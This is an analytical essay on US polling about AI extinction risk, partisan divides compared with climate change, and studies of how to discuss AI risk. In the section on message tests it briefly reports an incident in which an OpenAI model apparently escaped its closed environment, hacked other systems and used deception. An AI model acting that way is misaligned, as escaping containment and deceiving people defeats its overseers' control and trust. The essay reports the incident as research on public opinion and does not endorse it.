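There is little data for testing this, and Our World in Data, a research publication, notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. The best series on catastrophe comes from a question YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans in April 2023 about how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. The table adds results from later polls with the same wording, reported in YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025), YouGov (2026) and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

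| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| April 2026 | 45% |

The first poll came soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute published a widely reported letter calling for a pause in AI development. Concern then fell by 10 points in about 20 months, which is more than sampling error can easily explain, and later recovered. Attitude research would predict this pattern for a new subject that moves in and out of the news. By September 2026, concern was well above its 2023 level among liberals but not among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

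YouGov recruits its respondents from a panel that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves such polls out of its comparison of surveys because they can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. If YouGov's panel has not changed much, its bias should be similar in every poll, so the changes in concern between polls are more trustworthy than the level in any one of them.

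Pew's randomly recruited panel shows a more stable pattern for AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has since stayed between 50% and 52%. ChatGPT came out only about two weeks before the 2022 survey and became widely known before the 2023 survey, so a new product may have changed opinion quickly, but the change has lasted three years.

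General unease about AI therefore seems to have settled, while concern about extinction has varied more. This difference doesn't prove that newer opinions are less stable, because worry about global warming, a much older subject, rose by 5 points in seven months of 2015.

Other evidence suggests many people hold their views about AI catastrophe weakly. In April 2026, 18% of YouGov respondents were unsure how concerned they were about the end of the human race, up from 13% three years earlier. If opinion were becoming more settled, that share should have shrunk.

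Jain's poll gives clearer evidence. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought AI would probably end humanity ranked at least two other issues above it. Some may feel that nothing can be done, or may expect extinction only in the distant future. Others may have hardly thought about the question before answering.

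People who know more about AI seem to be more concerned. In the late 2024 poll, when concern was at its lowest, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. More recent surveys don't compare AI users with non-users, but an early YouGov poll did. In that poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is evidence against the idea that using AI reassures people, although early users may have been unusual. If learning about AI causes the concern, it could become firmer as more people learn about AI.

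### Reading the polls of September 2026

The highest figures come from a month of prominent warnings. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% in April does not establish that concern rose by 28 points in five months.

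Much of that difference may come from the questions. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, 55% were concerned in the YouGov poll (45 ÷ 82) and 74% in the Quinnipiac poll (73 ÷ 98). This shrinks the gap to about 20 points, even without adjusting for the wording.

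Concern probably did rise that month, as YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports. Quinnipiac could test how long the increase lasts by asking its question again after a few quiet months. If many people's concern depends on recent news, the share who are concerned should fall noticeably. Without a repeat survey, one taken during a wave of warnings is a poor guide to how many people a speaker will find worried the following spring.

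### A threat that may be only years away

Climate communicators have long dealt with the feeling that climate change will mostly harm other people, later. In April 2026, 68% of Americans thought global warming would do at least a moderate amount of harm to future generations, but only 45% thought it would do that much harm to them personally.

AI once seemed a distant problem too. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. They noted that some people ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. Experts now have to consider much earlier dates. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel predicted that 23% of the panellists would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed the rapid scenario.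 The institute first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, but corrected the wording after a critic pointed out that the experts had been predicting each other's answers.

Many people already accept that AI may become more intelligent than humans, but don't have a date in mind. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 10% said AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it was at least somewhat likely to become so eventually. With these listeners, a speaker can skip arguing that this is possible and discuss how soon it might happen. A forecast for 2030 also concerns the listener's own job, children and safety, so it is harder to leave to future generations.

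Very powerful AI could arrive by 2030 without causing a catastrophe by then. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and 10% by 2100, so about nine-tenths of that risk falls after 2030. A speaker who treats the arrival date of powerful AI as the date of a catastrophe is making a much stronger claim than the experts did.

Predicted dates can also turn out to be wrong. If a woman tells her friends that AI will surpass people by 2030 and it does not, they may dismiss her next warning. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, criticises advocates for treating 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge. A predicted year that passes uneventfully would embarrass AI safety advocates in much the same way. They would be safer giving a range of dates and saying that experts disagree, although this makes the threat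 feel less immediate.

Near dates also leave little time for conversation to become a habit. Eighteen years of surveys show no lasting growth in conversations about climate change, and in the rapid scenario AI safety advocates would have only about three years. They may do better talking to people while AI is in the news, when listeners have heard the same stories and their opinions are easier to change. Some of the concern this produces will probably fade, but that matters less if people must soon make a decision, such as how to vote or whether to support a safety law.

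## Does weaker partisan division make AI risk easier to discuss?

Conversations about how to vote or whether to support a safety law are partly political, and politics is closely tied to who talks about climate change. In December 2022, 68% of liberal Democrats discussed global warming with family and friends at least occasionally, compared with 11% of conservative Republicans. These were the most and least likely to talk of all the demographic groups that the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication examined. Americans are less divided by party over AI, which could make it easier to discuss, but this depends on why party matters so much for climate change.

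### Why conservative Republicans rarely talk about climate change

One possible reason is that Republicans are less concerned about global warming, and someone who thinks it is harmless has little reason to mention it. Another is that people fear an argument. Someone who is worried about warming may still avoid the subject with in-laws who vote the other way.

These explanations make different predictions. If concern explains the difference, Republicans and Democrats who are equally worried should talk roughly as often as each other. If fear of arguing explains it, worried people should talk less in politically mixed families than in families that all vote the same way.

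The center's analysis makes neither comparison, but some of its figures support concern as the explanation. It sorts Americans into six groups by their views on climate change. In the most worried group, the "Alarmed", 83% discussed global warming at least occasionally, compared with between 3% and 14% in four of the other five groups. The figure for conservative Republicans, 11%, is within that range, so if nearly all of them belong to these four groups, their lack of concern could fully explain why so few of them discuss global warming.

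People who identify with no party or have no interest in politics also rarely talked about global warming, with fewer than 30% doing so at least occasionally. They have no party position to defend, so lack of interest is a more likely reason than fear of political arguments.

Fear of an argument is hard to detect in these figures because it can keep people in both parties from talking. A worried Democrat who avoids the subject with her Republican brother lowers the share of Democrats who discuss it, so this fear could be common without widening the difference between the parties. But few of the people who stayed silent in Latkin and colleagues' survey mentioned it.

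Concern is therefore the better-supported explanation. If it is right, members of one party should not discuss AI catastrophe much less than members of the other, as long as both are similarly worried about it.

### How far apart are the parties on AI?

The table compares American polls about AI with the closest climate questions, which come from Pew surveys in 2022. The partisan gap is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans. The two rows marked with an asterisk show 2024 Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters instead.

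| View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's risks are very serious (September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI could destroy humanity, with at least a moderate risk* (September 2026) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| **Climate change is a major threat to the country** | 78% | 23% | 55 |
| Companies should pause AI development* (September 2026) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
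| Safety matters more than innovation in AI (September 2026) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| **The US should take steps to become carbon neutral by 2050** | 90% | 44% | 46 |

All the AI gaps are much smaller than the climate gaps, but they range from 1 point to 24.

The smallest partisan gap is in Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The parties may have been this close only briefly. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were concerned, compared with 46% of Democrats. Over the next two years, the Republican share fell by 9 points to 50%, while the Democratic share rose by 5 points to 51%.

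Polls from 2026 suggest that partisan views have kept changing. But the 24-point gap comes from a YouGov question about whether the risks were "very serious", which is a stronger statement than being more concerned than excited. The same question might have shown a gap of more than one point in 2025 too.

Around the start of June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too quickly. By late September, the figures were 76% and 54% in a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The partisan gap had grown from 5 points to 22.

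Some of that growth may come from comparing two pollsters with different samples and answer options. But the overall share who thought AI was moving too fast was 64% in September, close to the two-thirds that Gottfried and colleagues found in February. That similarity makes it more likely that the parties really did move apart.

### The danger to humanity

The question closest to AI catastrophe risk comes from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026. The 10-point gap between the two candidates' voters is a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 5 points if about 700 people in the sample voted for each candidate.

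The partisan gap disappears among the most pessimistic people. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that 17% of Americans thought it "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to think so. These people have the most reason to warn others, so a listener can't easily guess from such a warning how the speaker votes.

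Three years earlier, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see a danger. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats in an August 2023 YouGov poll thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. These percentages are not comparable with Politico's, because it is easier to agree that a threat "could someday" arise than that there is a moderate risk. But the change in which party is more concerned fits the other polls, including YouGov's finding that concern about human extinction has risen among liberals since 2023 but not among conservatives.

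### Regulation and the race with China

Americans in both parties want AI companies to be careful. The figures on safety and innovation come from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties also gave high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. This agreement dates back to at least mid-2024, when America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development.

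The parties differ more over what to give up for safety. In the Politico poll, 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted companies to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Republicans are also more likely to consider competing with countries such as China highly important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Republicans put more weight on competition than Democrats do, but this doesn't seem to be because they think the United States is losing. The South China Morning Post reports that 30% of Republicans think China is ahead in AI, compared with 43% of Democrats. Someone who proposes a slowdown to a Republican friend will probably still hear about China, much as someone who proposes cutting American emissions often hears about Chinese coal plants.

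America's New Majority Project found that support for limits on AI weakens when voters hear that the United States could fall behind China, but most still favour caution when pollsters mention this risk. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

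Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend on who is president. Gottfried and colleagues report that 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024, under Joe Biden. By February 2026, under Trump, this had fallen to 61%. Among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. The technology changed for everyone over those two years, so the change of government more likely explains why the parties moved in opposite directions.

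A Democrat who hears a call for "government regulation" may picture Trump's officials writing the rules. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the EU. A speaker could avoid some of this partisan reaction by describing a particular safeguard, such as independent testing, before discussing who should run it.

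### AI companies

Party differences over AI companies are newer. In 2024, OpenAI's score in a yearly ranking of company reputations was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, Axios reports. These are points on a reputation score, so they can't be compared directly with the gaps in the table, which are based on percentages of people. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but it was only 1 point for Anthropic, which had refused to let the Trump administration use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

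Gottfried and colleagues found the same pattern for AI companies in general. In February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were not confident that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties did not differ meaningfully.

The closest climate question is how much people worry about the environmental impact of different industries. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reports a 2025 poll in which Democrats worried more than Republicans about every industry listed. The gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

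The quotations from company leaders that ControlAI recommends may work differently on Democrats and Republicans, because distrust of those leaders can weaken their warnings but strengthen the case for regulating their companies.

### Would a smaller gap get people talking?

A small partisan gap does not mean that people agree. Suppose two strangers each say whether they think there is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. If one voted for Harris and the other for Trump, the chance that they disagree is:

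0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.46

The table shows the chance that each type of pair disagrees, and repeats the calculation for the question of whether climate change is a major threat. It counts Harris voters as Democrats and Trump voters as Republicans.

| Pair | Disagree about AI | Disagree about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Two Democrats | 42% | 34% |
| Two Republicans | 48% | 35% |
| One of each | 46% | 65% |

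On climate change, two people from different parties are nearly twice as likely to disagree as two people from the same party. On AI, party makes almost no difference, but more than four in ten pairs disagree whether or not they share a party. Friends and relatives influence each other, so they probably disagree less often than strangers.

Someone who avoids discussing climate change with relatives from the other party would therefore gain little by avoiding AI with them too. But they would also lose party as a clue to who agrees with them. Students in Geiger and Swim's study were more willing to speak when they expected the audience to agree, and party is one of the few things people often know about each other's politics. Without that clue, a cautious person may find it harder to choose whom to talk to.

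Disagreement may also be easier to bear when it has nothing to do with party. A man who tells his sister that AI will never escape human control is rejecting her prediction without attacking the politicians she votes for. This is plausible, but the polls measure opinions about AI, not how it feels to argue about it.

If concern is the main reason people talk about AI catastrophe risk, Harris and Trump voters should talk about it almost equally often, since 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters see at least a moderate risk. Suppose, using invented rates, that 48% of people who see at least a moderate risk talk about it, and 18% of everyone else. Then 39% of Harris voters would talk about it (0.70 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.18) and 36% of Trump voters (0.60 × 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.18). That 3-point difference is much smaller than the 57-point gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans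 on climate change.

Closing the gap between the parties would get more people talking only if the quieter party rose to the level of the other, and both could also end up equally quiet. Party division may be part of why liberal Democrats talk about climate change so much, since their party fights over it at every election. Jain found that few voters rank AI among their most important issues, so AI catastrophe does not yet have a similar place in politics. Advocates who keep AI risk out of party politics may avoid some arguments but also lose the people who enjoy talking about politics.

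### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change did not always divide Americans by party. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s, Gallup still found that about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

By then party leaders were taking sides. Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. George W. Bush, a Republican, rejected it soon after he became president in 2001, and Gore later became the best-known campaigner on climate change. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about two-fifths of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun, a gap of more than 30 points that had been almost zero roughly ten years earlier.

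Voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, which would explain why the parties' supporters split after their leaders did. Voters may also react against politicians they dislike. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that Republicans became more sceptical of climate change partly in response to Democratic politicians, who often appeared in news coverage of it.

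### Is AI going the same way?

President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk from AI, according to The Express Tribune, and opposes slowing its development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. In July 2026 he said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period".

If voters respond to AI as they did to climate change, Trump's position could reassure Republicans and alarm Democrats. Most of the change in opinion since 2023 fits this. But the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI had already risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, when Biden was president, so Trump's policies can't explain the whole increase. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a more likely reason for the earlier rise.

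Partisan differences in worry about jobs may show that party loyalty is starting to shape how people feel about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of employed Democrats but 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But Bloom and Makridis (2026) report in *The Politics of AI* that 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years.

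The parties' expectations are thus nearly the same, although their worries differ by 18 points. The questions differ, since people may worry about something unlikely, and losing hours is more common than losing a job. But if Democrats were more worried only because their jobs were in greater danger, they should also have been more likely to expect to lose them.

Bloom and Makridis found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, but the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for education, industry and occupation. Democrats were much more likely to have a degree, and people with degrees use AI more. Some of the party gaps in concern about AI could likewise reflect age or education rather than politics.

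### Evidence that concern still crosses party lines

Many Republicans have not adopted Trump's position on AI, and some may not know what it is. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure. While 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, only 28% thought Trump did.

Some Republicans in the large "not sure" group may adopt Trump's view once they hear more about it, as many Republicans adopted their leaders' views on climate change. Others may continue to disagree with him. A pollster could test this by telling half of a Republican sample what Trump thinks about slowing AI before asking everyone for their own view.

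Neither party has made AI its own issue. Labow reports that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

The people warning about AI risk are also politically mixed. Elon Musk, who spent heavily to help elect Trump in 2024, endorsed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Climate change had no messenger like Musk in the 2000s, when the best-known person warning about it was Al Gore, the Democratic nominee for president in 2000.

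Concern is also too widespread to be confined to one party. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival. If Democrats and people who lean towards them make up half of all adults, then even if all of them were concerned, 46% of everyone else would have to be concerned too ((73 − 50) ÷ 50).

The partisan gap on AI risk is therefore likely to stay much smaller than the climate gap for now, but that may not last. Climate opinion took about a decade to divide, and polls on the speed of AI development suggest that AI opinion could divide faster. The best way for advocates to prevent this is probably to make sure Republicans hear about AI risk from other Republicans.

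### Should speakers compare AI with climate change?

The comparison with climate change, which ControlAI's guide puts first, could bring party division into a conversation that would otherwise have little of it. People who favour the comparison point out that most listeners already know scientists warned about climate change before ordinary people could see much of it, so the speaker does not have to explain how that can happen.

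Critics within AI safety reply that Americans associate climate change so strongly with the left that the comparison could make AI risk sound like a left-wing cause. Conservatives might then reject concerns about AI risk for the same reasons they reject climate policy. The critics also expect resistance from some people on the left, who may see AI catastrophe as a distraction from climate change.

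The polls support the critics when the listener is a Republican. A comparison is most useful when it starts from something the listener already accepts and leads to something they doubt. Among Democrats, 78% see climate change as a major threat, and 70% of Harris voters see at least a moderate risk from AI, so a speaker can usually start from climate change. Only 23% of Republicans see climate change as a major threat, while 60% of Trump voters see at least a moderate risk from AI. A typical Trump voter may well accept that AI is a risk but probably rejects the claim about climate change, so a speaker who uses climate change to persuade him is starting from the claim he is more likely to doubt.

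If he thinks scientists exaggerated the danger of climate change, the comparison also gives him a reason to think AI researchers are exaggerating. If he says so, the speaker may spend the rest of the conversation defending climate science.

When a speaker compares AI risk to climate change, listeners who care about the environment may think the speaker is talking about AI's emissions. AI's data centres use a lot of electricity, and in the Energy Policy Institute's poll 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact.

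Some critics prefer to compare AI development with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or dangerous in order to study them. In both cases, researchers promise benefits from creating something that might escape their control. But since the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans have also divided by party over whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. This comparison could also make AI risk partisan, with the parties' positions reversed.

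ControlAI also suggests comparing AI to bridges and aircraft, which is politically safer because no party opposes inspecting them. These comparisons show why engineers should test something before the public depends on it, but they are a poor match for a machine that acts on its own. A speaker could also skip the comparison and start from the principle that people should keep control of AI, which about 8 in 10 Americans want the government to prioritise.

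Comparing AI risk to climate change still makes sense with a listener who is known to worry about climate change. Using the comparison with everyone, or in public, could lead people to associate concern about AI with one political side.

### Outside the United States

Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) compared 25 countries and found that conservative views were linked to climate scepticism more strongly and consistently in the United States than in the other countries, most of which showed only a weak link. They concluded that little about conservatism itself leads people to reject climate science, which suggests that American politics produced much of the division there.

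British parties broadly agreed on climate change for decades before dividing over it. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, warned the United Nations about climate change in 1989, and a later Conservative government wrote the target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law. In 2025 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned that target. A small gap between the parties on AI today could likewise widen, in Britain as elsewhere.

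Pollsters have published much less about party differences over AI catastrophe in other countries. The American figures are a poor guide to those differences, because Trump's position and the race with China affect American voters more directly than voters elsewhere. In countries where climate change never divided the parties much, AI has less of an advantage as a topic of conversation, and a speaker can compare the two with less risk of starting a political argument.

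## What do direct tests of talking about AI risk show?

Nobody seems to have published a study that randomly assigned people to discuss AI catastrophe risk with someone they know. A few people have asked listeners whether an interview or a talk changed their minds, but without a comparison group. The larger studies mostly test things people read, so they don't measure the effect of talking with a friend.

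### Interviews with AI researchers

The test closest to a private conversation is a set of interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and discussed them with the researcher. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again five to six months later, and 82 replied. 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

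These are high figures for one conversation. The release of ChatGPT can't explain them, because it came after the follow-up. But Gates did not track a comparison group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed, and a "lasting effect" doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers became more worried.

During the interviews, Gates also asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. Still, those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a rank correlation of 0.49), so they were not just being polite.

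### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped evaluate his own talk.

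About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the first survey, 113 answered the second, and the main analysis covers the 89 who answered both. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

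The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%, while the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The change in estimates depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

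| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern is plausible, since someone who already knows the arguments has less to learn from hearing them again. However, 20% of the experts is only two people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the arguments may have decided that they had known little beforehand. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

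The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same wording as the poll and the audience question. People who come to hear an argument are probably more open to it than a relative who hears it over dinner.

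The lack of a control group matters less here than in the 2015 climate panel in one respect, because little else could have changed people's estimates within an hour or so. But everyone had just listened to Soares and knew which answer he hoped for. Answering anonymously reduces the pressure to give that answer but doesn't remove it. If Kestin and Soares had randomly chosen half of the people who wanted to come, sent them to a talk on another subject instead, and surveyed everyone a month later, they could have checked whether the two groups still differed.

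Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. If none of them changed their estimates, the average rise among all 129 would be about 4.4 points (6.4 × 89 ÷ 129). However, most of the audience watched two people talk on a stage rather than talking themselves.

### Vivid stories and short texts

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis, with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, while others described the scale of the problem in numbers.

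Participants were more concerned about AI risks after reading any of the stories, but the stories about a victim raised concern more. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this difference in vividness accounted for all of the extra concern. The analysis can't rule out that feeling more concerned made people remember the story as more vivid.

None of the stories was about people losing control of AI. The most compelling one described a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only invented story, as the others were based on news reports. So a story about a possible future can be compelling, at least if it has a person in it. The end of humanity is harder to describe, because the harm comes from how many people would die and nobody has suffered it yet.

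Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four short texts on 100 Americans, including 20 friends and relatives. Each person read one text, chosen at random, for about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. But Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand, and asking people whether a text made them more concerned encourages them to say yes.

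Wilson also misreads an effect size of 0.228 as showing that reading had a moderate effect on concern. This statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much concern differed among readers of the four texts, and those differences were not statistically significant. Wilson could not measure the effect of reading about AI risk because the study had no group that read something unrelated.

Other tests of written arguments have been mostly inconclusive. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a small poll of Americans with results so confusing that the pollsters ran four versions of it.

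Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, who saw headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines did not distract people from the present harms. Neuroscience News reports that participants were much more worried about present risks than about a future catastrophe. Raising catastrophe with a friend therefore probably won't make them care less about discrimination or misinformation, though they will probably already care more about those harms than about catastrophe.

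### Do jobs and children move people more than extinction?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should start with those nearer harms. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from its June 2025 survey of five countries, so it had reason to favour the strategy it was testing.

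On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages. In each set, they picked the messages that gave the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

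Jobs came first and children second, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle and existential risk last. In the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the abstract it did worst in every group.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it is good at ranking them but bad at measuring how persuasive each one is. If everyone found the three extinction messages compelling but the other 15 slightly more so, the extinction messages would lose every comparison with the others, even though they might have persuaded nearly as many people on their own. Nobody in the study had to sign or write anything. Jobs won this test of what would make people act, yet people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to jobs with political action. They cared about jobs but often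 thought it was up to them to retrain.

With only three messages per theme, the wording of a single message can also matter a lot. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme. Better-written messages about existential risk might have scored higher. Weapons of mass destruction are also part of AI catastrophe risk, so the result is stronger evidence against talking about extinction than against talking about catastrophe in general.

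Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They say they have not tested these explanations for AI. The explanation about unfamiliar dangers fits the finding that weather was the most common subject of climate conversations.

### Has 2026 overtaken the result?

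Pollsters asked about concern for human survival on its own in autumn 2026, so the high concern they found does not contradict the message test. A mother can be very concerned about extinction and still choose a message about her children's safety over one about the end of humanity. Concern also had not made AI a priority for most voters earlier that year. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

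A newer message test is a more serious challenge. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions while listening to a script. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing but conservatives did not, and the script failed to make catastrophe seem plausible.

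For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the "Hugging Face" incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

The incident may not fully explain the result, because focus groups are small and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Still, the result agrees with Ward's experiment on vivid stories, and it suggests that messages about existential risk did badly in 2025 partly because campaigners had fewer real events to describe.

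The script still began with jobs, harm to children and other current problems before moving on to the incident and then catastrophe. Trippenbach's team may therefore be right about where to start, even if extinction is no longer as weak a subject as it was. Repeating their test with a message about a real incident would be a cheap way to find out.

### What people who talk about AI risk report

People who regularly raise AI risk have written about how those conversations go. They can describe what listeners say, but they choose whom to talk to, remember some conversations better than others, and rarely learn what their listeners think a month later.

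Wilson found friends and family hard to persuade. A common reply was that people always fear new technology and the disasters never come. Pointing out that public concern had helped to reduce nuclear risks often countered this. Another was that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn on anyone, which was often countered by explaining how an AI might follow a goal too literally. Saying that experts were worried persuaded only some people.

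Listeners' politeness is a good reason to distrust a speaker's impression that a conversation succeeded. Wilson thanks friends and relatives who may have been "too polite to tell me to stop". Wright and Irwin found that people keep quiet about climate change to protect their relationships, and listeners can appear to agree for the same reason.

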